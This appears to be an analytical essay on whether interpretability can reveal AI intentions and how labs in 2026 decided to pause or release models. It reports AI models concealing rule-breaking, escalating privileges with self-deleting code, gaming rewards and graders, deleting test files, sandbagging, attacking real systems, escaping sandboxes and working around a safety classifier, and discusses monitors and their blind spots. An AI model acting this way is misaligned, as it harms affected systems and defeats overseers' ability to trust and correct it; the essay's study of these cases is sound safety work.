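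The written reasoning might have been enough to raise the alarm. OpenAI's report on the breach, as Henry quotes it, says the company's current monitoring system, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the agents reached Hugging Face. METR did not investigate the claims in OpenAI's report, so this one rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

When outsiders can't read a model's activations, Henry proposes running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations as a proxy. The rhyme experiments suggest this proxy could be poor, since even models of similar size differed in whether they used the rhyme information at the line break. The second model's activations might help an investigator notice a suspicious passage, but they would not show what the first model was planning when it wrote the passage.

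## What does a partial reading say about a model's intentions?

Suppose the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had been able to read the agents' activations, and had found a feature for concealment active while one agent edited a log file. They might have reported that the agent was trying to hide something. That conclusion combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
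|---|---|
| The model represents concealment. | A feature, probe or description picks out the idea here but not in comparable harmless text. |
| The idea influences the action. | Changing the representation changes how often the model edits the log. |
| The idea describes the model's own action. | The reading differs when the model only reads or writes about someone else hiding something. |
| The idea reflects a lasting aim. | The same aim explains behaviour across many tasks, including where it doesn't help with the task at hand. |

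Finding a concept in a model's internal representations is weak evidence that the model intends to act on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "black" (for "blackmail"), and later "threat" and "survival". But in 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail. The emails would make any attentive reader think of blackmail, even one with no intention of trying it.

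It can also be hard to tell whose action a representation describes. The J-lens listed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.5 detected a deception while reading search results that an auditor had fabricated. It listed the same word when Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and considered inserting one to present as a discovery.

The clearest signs of a lasting aim come from models that researchers have deliberately given one. One such model, like the model in the NLA auditing test, had learned to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. At the start of this model's replies, the J-lens listed "reward" or "bias" even when the prompt was unrelated, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. It listed neither word for a model without the hidden objective.

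A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and when it answered ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud". But many of these words had first appeared earlier, after the model was trained on documents describing the cheats and before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. At that stage, the words may have reflected associations with coding that the model had learned from the documents, rather than an aim it was pursuing.

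### Cover-ups by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 report on the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, called a system card, describes a few cases in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done.

In one case, the model had to edit files it didn't have permission to change. It found a way to run code with extra privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and it designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup, and a verbaliser like the one in an NLA described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

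In another case, the model was not supposed to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

The database case is good evidence of representation because the model's active features can be compared at two points in one transcript. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active only after the answer appeared. The model also wrote out its reasoning about how to avoid suspicion, so a person could have found the concealment without reading activations.

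The permissions case relies more on the internal evidence, and that evidence is harder to interpret. Code that gains privileges and deletes itself resembles malware, so features for malware might also be active if the model were reviewing someone else's code. The verbaliser might have inferred the motive from the same clues. When Anthropic monitored training transcripts for such features, it used Claude to group them and removed groups in which the model was just reading about the concept or writing fiction. This filter removes obvious topic matches, but it depends on another model's judgement.

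A third episode shows that two readings can point to different conclusions about how the model views its own action. A safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting in a script. The model agreed with the block, then wrote a script that let the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features represented the act of getting around a check, not a judgement by the model that this was wrong.

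### An influence in both directions

In a separate episode, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic tested the feature's influence by strengthening and weakening it. Strengthening it made the model more likely to stop and refuse, whereas it should have made the search more common if the feature was driving it. Weakening it also made the search less common, because the model no longer considered looking in memory and tried ordinary methods.

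Anthropic suggests that the "unsafe" feature both leads the model to consider the risky option and carries a negative association that can lead to refusal when the feature is strong enough. When the feature is active, it could therefore be helping to cause an action or to prevent it.

Some representations with no obvious connection to wrongdoing made destructive actions more likely. When Anthropic added vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. A monitor that checked only for malicious ideas would miss this cause.

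### Was the model just trying to finish the task?

Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. Several details support this. The model usually broke rules when something blocked its progress. During the credentials search, features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method were active alongside features for risk. In the permissions-setting episode, the model wrote a clean script after the classifier blocked it a second time.

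However, the model did not need to hide anything to finish its tasks, because its edit to the files would have worked whether or not the code deleted itself. In another test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secure computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, but it also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

The concealment would make more sense if the model's goal were to get its work accepted. That goal is broader than any one user's task but still related to it, and it could persist across tasks because training often rewards work that a grader accepts. Anthropic compared the trained model with its pretrained version and found that cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most, while deception and concealment had decreased modestly. Training may therefore have strengthened the habit of taking shortcuts,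 but this comparison doesn't suggest that it strengthened concealment.

The evidence therefore counts against an unrelated goal but doesn't rule out a standing tendency to seek approval. Researchers could look for that tendency by repeating the tasks with and without a later review. If the model hid its violations only when it expected a review, the concealment would depend on what others might think of the work.

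Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* is more sceptical, arguing that explainable misbehaviour is hard to distinguish from real misalignment and that Anthropic is in effect using deployment as the test. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none by the final version.

### Removing the idea of a test

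In the blackmail simulation, the J-lens also listed "fake" and "fictional", so the model may have declined partly because it recognised a test. To see whether these ideas affected the outcome, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 such words and fragments at every token, across the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each:

| | Unmodified model | Ideas of a test removed |
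|---|---|---|
| Model states that it is in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

This is evidence that recognising the test influenced the model's behaviour. When the model attempted blackmail, it treated the shutdown as real and concluded that it had no other option. In most of the other runs it still declined on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

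The 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in real life. Removing words such as "experiment" and "fake" from every token could also affect how the model reasons about other things. The attempts occurred in a scenario designed to make blackmail tempting, so they do not show that the model has a lasting wish to blackmail people.

Anthropic suppressed vectors related to being tested or monitored in an early version of Mythos Preview, and suppressed random vectors as a control for side effects. Suppressing the test-related vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests. Suppressing random vectors had smaller or no clear effects. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the test-related vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than an unmodified Opus 4.6.

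### What did the model believe?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic explained that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

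In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

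Anthropic tested this stated belief by showing separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, while the original model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. When they added realistic evidence, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still went ahead about as often as before. It stopped pursuing the upload by that route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

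Natural language autoencoders gave weaker evidence. In 234 actions, the model had explicitly called its environment simulated, but in 44 of these (19%) the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the environment was real. One description mentioned that a real payment page had loaded. But the model could represent a page as looking real without concluding that it was outside a simulation. Other descriptions suggested that the model was building a justification for continuing, but Anthropic points out that they might just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument at the time.

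Anthropic looked for the same signs of rationalisation in another model involved in the incidents. They appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued with its task anyway, and did not appear reliably in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers the interpretability results for both models only weakly suggestive.

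Researchers learned more about the models' aims by changing the transcripts. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing. When researchers gave the other model an approved way to abandon the task, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. A model determined to break into other systems would have had little reason to quit. Anthropic found no evidence of a goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the incidents.

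### How often would an alarm be right?

Concealment appears to be rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 episodes involves concealment, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 episodes:

| Flagged by | Concealment (100 episodes) | No concealment (99,900 episodes) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
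| One detector | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two independent detectors | 81 | About 10 | 89% |
| Two detectors that share half their false alarms | 81 | About 500 | 14% |

About 8% of the first detector's flags are correct, because harmless episodes far outnumber cases of concealment. If a second detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag only 1% of the 999 false alarms, so requiring both flags would leave about ten. However, this would also miss 19 cases of concealment instead of 10.

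Independence means that, among harmless episodes, a false alarm from one detector doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two methods that read the same activations usually aren't independent. For example, when a model reviews malware written by someone else, its activations contain the idea of concealment. A feature-based monitor and a verbaliser could both detect that idea and wrongly attribute it to the model's own action. The last row of the table shows how much of the benefit is lost if the second method repeats half of the first method's mistakes.

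Anthropic's feature monitoring for Mythos Preview flagged a transcript when a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Each feature would therefore flag about 1% of similar transcripts even if none involved misconduct. Monitoring many features at once adds to the false alarms, so Anthropic sorted and reviewed the flagged transcripts before drawing conclusions.

Identifying rarer misconduct takes stronger evidence. If only one case in a million involved misconduct, and two independent detectors as good as those in the example both flagged a case, they would be right less than 1% of the time.

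A different source of evidence helps more than a second reading of the same source. Investigators can check system logs, or edit the transcript and see whether the model's action changes. They can also compare activations with the written reasoning, although errors can affect that comparison too. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to its reasoning and about 50% without it. The model's claims about a simulation had misled the monitor, and a second monitor reading the same claims might have made the same mistake.

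### Why a clean reading reassures less

In the example, only 10 of the 98,911 episodes that the first detector doesn't flag involve concealment. A clean reading therefore lowers the chance of concealment from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. But the second figure depends on the 90% catch rate, and developers can measure a catch rate only on kinds of concealment they already know about. If the detector caught 10% of an unfamiliar kind, a clean reading would lower the chance only to 1 in 1,100.

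Even an alarm that is probably false gives investigators a specific place to check, while a clean reading doesn't tell them where to look for something the detector missed. A developer with a perfect detector would need about 3 million clean transcripts that resembled future use to be 95% confident that a model conceals its actions less than once in a million transcripts. If the detector caught only 10% of cases, the developer would need about 30 million.

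In one case, an SAE probably missed Mythos Preview's reasoning about a grader. The model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files. The verbaliser's output referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, although the model's own text never referred to grading. The SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the feature. If so, an auditor using only the SAE would have found no sign of this reasoning.

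In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that it is hard to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception. Even someone who understood 99% of the model could not be sure that the remaining 1% held no such mechanism. Nanda once thought that interpretability should offer a reliable way to catch a deceptive AI, because the AI could say whatever its developers wanted to hear but could not fake its internal processing nearly as easily. He now argues that interpretability has serious flaws of its own, including superposition and the errors in its tools.

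One commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations capture perhaps 20–50% of the small parts they try to explain. A third objected that reconstructed features can carry hidden information, so the supposedly understood part might not be safe either.

Another criticism is that Nanda's comparison between reading activations and methods that rely on a model's outputs may not hold for commercial chatbots. The output-based methods have worked well on experimental models, but companies put much more effort into making a commercial chatbot sound friendly, so its activations might be a better guide to its intentions than its words. This is a good reason to keep reading activations, but it doesn't solve the problem of proving that a model has no hidden intentions.

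Nanda's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. He doubts that current approaches will make safeguards highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people. One standard he suggests for high reliability is stopping 99.9% of catastrophes. He still thinks interpretability is useful for earlier systems, partly because its errors may differ from those of other methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

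In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors could both recognize harmless models and detect ones that were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

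After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Probes for deception correctly flagged a sandbagger on many tests, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors struggled to decide which readings to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

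The game was unusually hard in one respect, because the first team had trained the models to underperform without reasoning about it in writing. It also had only one team of auditors and too few models to estimate general error rates.

Training a sandbagger on one correct example from a test was enough to restore its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer could use this training to measure a model's real ability without first finding out whether it was sandbagging.

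## How is a decision to pause or proceed made without a full explanation?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held some models back and released others, although they could not explain most of what happened inside any of them. The main decisions were:

| Date (2026) | Developer | What prompted it | Evidence from model internals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview began gaming its rewards in training | None cited | Undid three days of training |
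| February to June | Anthropic | Cyber abilities of its Mythos-class models | None cited | Limited access to selected partners until it had stronger safeguards |
| April | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks | None cited | Froze changes to the tasks for about a month |
| July | OpenAI | Agents under test broke into Hugging Face | None cited | Deactivated and encrypted the main model involved |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Tests of GPT-6 Astra's coding and cyber abilities | None cited | Paused parts of Astra's development |
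| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in | None cited | Paused some training for two weeks |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Claude models attacked real systems during tests | Only in the later investigation | Paused cyber evaluations and higher-risk training |
| Late September | OpenAI | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | None cited | Paused other training and tool use for its most capable models |
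| 22 September | Anthropic | Planned release of Claude Opus 5.5 | Supporting evidence in system cards for earlier models | Released it with misalignment risk rated "low" |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None cited | Shelved the October release |

The reasons the companies have given suggest that these pauses were responses to what their models did, to tests of what the models could do, and to faults in training, rather than to anything found by examining a model's internals.

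Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In February, Mythos Preview started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model that had not yet learned these habits and changed the training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards.

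By April, faults in the environments were appearing faster than Anthropic could fix them. Some training runs had also accidentally used the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments and reinstated them only after repairs.

OpenAI's pause of 7 August followed internal evaluations that showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Those evaluations measured Astra's capabilities but not its intentions. The two-week training pause that Forlini reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) came after the Hugging Face break-in.

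News agencies disagree about the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Both explanations concern behaviour, as does the reason that Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, gave for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

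Anthropic turned to interpretability after its incidents, using natural language autoencoders and the template lens. But it says it most trusts the chain of thought and the models' answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both depend on a model being able to identify why it acted and reporting it honestly.

Much of the paused work resumed quickly. By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted its cyber evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning, though some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor. OpenAI said in August that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until they met a new security standard, and that safety and alignment work would move to the new systems first. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. The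 Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume the training it paused in September only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

### What the written policies ask for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company intends to manage severe risks from its models. Under version 3, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and maintains a roadmap of planned safety work. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, each get a chance to veto major advances in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

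The policy calls for a strong argument about risk, which can rest on many kinds of evidence. It doesn't require an explanation of the model's internals before release.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objects that version 3 abandons Anthropic's earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Under such a commitment, Anthropic could have reason to stop if it didn't understand a model well enough to vouch for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin at length, and thezvi reports that he defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

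The August Risk Report is an example of an argument under the new policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covers the period up to 15 July and raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to behaviour in evaluations. In one, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

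Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, which in plainer words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm on average.
3. Severe misalignment that affects the models everywhere, but that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts would do little harm on average.
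5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by unnoticed misalignment that affects the models everywhere.
7. Anthropic has examined the possible threats thoroughly enough.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into the models is low.

A full explanation of the models would help most with the third claim. Without one, Anthropic relies on four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it tried to produce misalignment, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together.

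Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, or 20%, and that each argument halves them. Four independent arguments bring the odds down to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If the arguments all depend on one assumption, such as that the models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, together they may halve the odds only once, to 1 to 8, or 11%. Anthropic lists this kind of problem among the report's limitations, saying that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

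OpenAI has proposed using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Only the last argument requires knowing something about the model's intentions, so safety cases for opaque models tend to rely on the other two. OpenAI's security standard for Astra is an example, since it limits the damage the model could do whatever its aims are.

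### What METR's reviews add

On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of the August report. According to thezvi, the review questions Anthropic's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether the reasoning was coherent, but not whether Anthropic had left out important evidence.

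Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

METR made a similar distinction between a conclusion and the argument for it when reviewing the risk that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic rated this risk very low in February, but METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

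That disagreement continued with the release of Mythos 5.2 in November. METR had just estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. thezvi tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low, but objected to its decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. So people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when it concerns the speed of research, which is measurable, and a threshold for dangerous intentions would be even harder to apply.

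Since October, six staff at METR, an outside evaluator, have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that such access still depends on company policy, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

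Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

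### When is a pause to investigate worth it?

A simple example shows how the value of a pause depends on the tools available. The units are arbitrary. Releasing a model gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Keeping the model back gains and loses nothing. The expected value of releasing it now is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

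The developer could instead pause to run a test, at a cost of 1, and release the model only if the test doesn't flag it. Suppose the test catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The developer gains 10 only if the model is safe and passes, and loses 100 only if the model is unsafe and the test misses it:

0.95 × 0.90 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 − 1 = 8.55 − 1 − 1 = 6.55

The pause is worth more than an immediate release. With a test that catches only 30% of unsafe models, the result is different:

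0.95 × 0.90 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.70 × 100 − 1 = 8.55 − 3.5 − 1 = 4.05

The developer would now do slightly better to release the model without testing it. Testing breaks even at a catch rate of 39%. Below that, the delay and the safe models it blocks outweigh the harm it prevents.

The value of a pause to investigate therefore depends on how likely the investigation is to find a problem. In the earlier audit of a deliberately misaligned model, an agent with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. That result comes from one artificial model, so it doesn't tell us the detection rate for real ones. But if a developer's best test detected 15% of unsafe models, the pause in this example would be worth 3.3.

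A flag can justify holding a model back even if the flag is probably wrong. With the better test, only about 30% of flagged models are unsafe, but at these stakes a release loses value on average whenever the chance that the model is unsafe is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

The decision depends on the stakes as much as on the test. If an unsafe release lost 1,000 instead of 100, releasing immediately would be worth −40.5, and pausing for the better test and then releasing any model that passed would be worth −2.45. Both values are negative, so the developer should not release the model at all. The test would have to catch about 85% of unsafe models to justify a release at those stakes. A test might be too weak to justify a pause when the possible harm is moderate, or to justify a release when the harm is extreme.

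### Reasons to pause that don't depend on reading the model

Most of the pauses in 2026 had purposes other than testing for hidden intentions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which it runs models. Measures like these reduce the harm an unsafe model can do. In the example, if the delay itself lost 1 but the measures cut the possible loss from 100 to 60, the expected value would rise from 4.5 to 5.5, even if the developer learned nothing about the model.

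Anthropic's evaluation monitor blocks a model's escape attempt before the command runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. It responds to what the model tries to do, so it doesn't need an explanation of why. It can still fail if it doesn't detect that an attempt is an escape.

A developer can also use a pause to repair the training process, as Anthropic did in February and April. Repairs lower the chance that the model is unsafe. If they reduced that chance from 5% to 3%, a pause costing 1 would be worth 5.7.

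To test whether such repairs matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. The resulting model was willing to break out of a simulated sandbox, attack simulated outside systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public models, misbehaved less in the same simulations. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic obtained it without explaining the model's internal plans. The experiment doesn't show that flawed environments caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says they are not the only source of misalignment.

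Pauses also leave time to search records. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic ran a first scan over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, so behavioural evidence can be incomplete even when every action is on record.

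Finally, a pause can give outside reviewers time to examine the evidence, companies time to protect their systems, and governments time to write rules. Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, after strengthening its cyber safeguards. Selected partners could use them for cyberdefence in the meantime. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by waiting, but that the delay let many companies secure their systems before such models became common.

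### Pausing because nobody can explain the model

The strongest argument for pausing is that no developer knows how to measure the chance that the model is unsafe, which is 5% in the example. If it were 10%, releasing the model immediately would be worth −1 instead of 4.5. A developer who can't tell 5% from 10% doesn't know whether a release is a good bet.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows how far off an estimate can be. Its audits before release found no sign of misalignment as severe as the model showed when it uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has now added one but says that other gaps probably remain.

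Anthropic cites the difficulty of explaining models as one reason to slow the whole industry, so that safety research can keep up with what models can do. Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed.

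David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for Astra, before he resigned. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that changing this will take a different culture as well as new rules and laws. His view carries weight because he worked closely with the evidence OpenAI used to describe its models' risks.

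Others argue that time is short. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Such short timelines are unusual even among people who worry about these risks, but the argument for slowing down doesn't depend on them. If AI is speeding up its own development, as METR found at Anthropic, developers will have less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

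One reply is that a pause doesn't make a model easier to understand. If the tools haven't improved by the end of it, the developer still can't tell 5% from 10%. Supporters of a pause therefore have to say how people would use the time. The strongest proposals would work even with poor tools, such as repairing training or containing the model.

Amodei replies that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier, which he argues is a reason for companies to slow down together instead of one at a time. But any leading company can use this argument to justify continuing. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's deals for computing power and its heavy spending on automating AI research, which are hard to reconcile with its calls for a slower pace. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and began before his call for a slowdown.

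### Proceeding on the evidence of behaviour

A developer can have reason to release a model that it knows it doesn't understand. Few technologies are fully explained, and the decision depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. Anthropic takes this position each time it releases a model with a risk rating of "low", and METR's agreement about the risk gives that position some outside support.

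Behavioural tests can also show whether a problem is getting better. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

Those results are less reassuring than they look. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the 30% figure to draw conclusions about a real system. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did in the Mythos 5 incident. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

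Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a more sceptical case for proceeding. It argues that there is little evidence that agents act of their own volition, even in the Hugging Face case, but accepts that they can do great damage as tools. It recommends examining the actual pathways to a catastrophe, arguing that this is likely to reveal practical ways to prevent one. On this view, developers should spend less effort working out a model's goals and more on blocking those pathways.

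Some of Anthropic's own failures support that advice. According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure in the August Risk Report is unrelated to misalignment. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. Even a perfect explanation of the models' plans would not have fixed this.

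Developers can block only the routes they know about. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed sandbox by using a vulnerability that was unknown at the time. A capable model that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle may find routes that its developers missed, whether or not it has a will of its own. How hard it will look and what would make it stop depend on its internal planning, which behavioural tests can show only for the situations they include.
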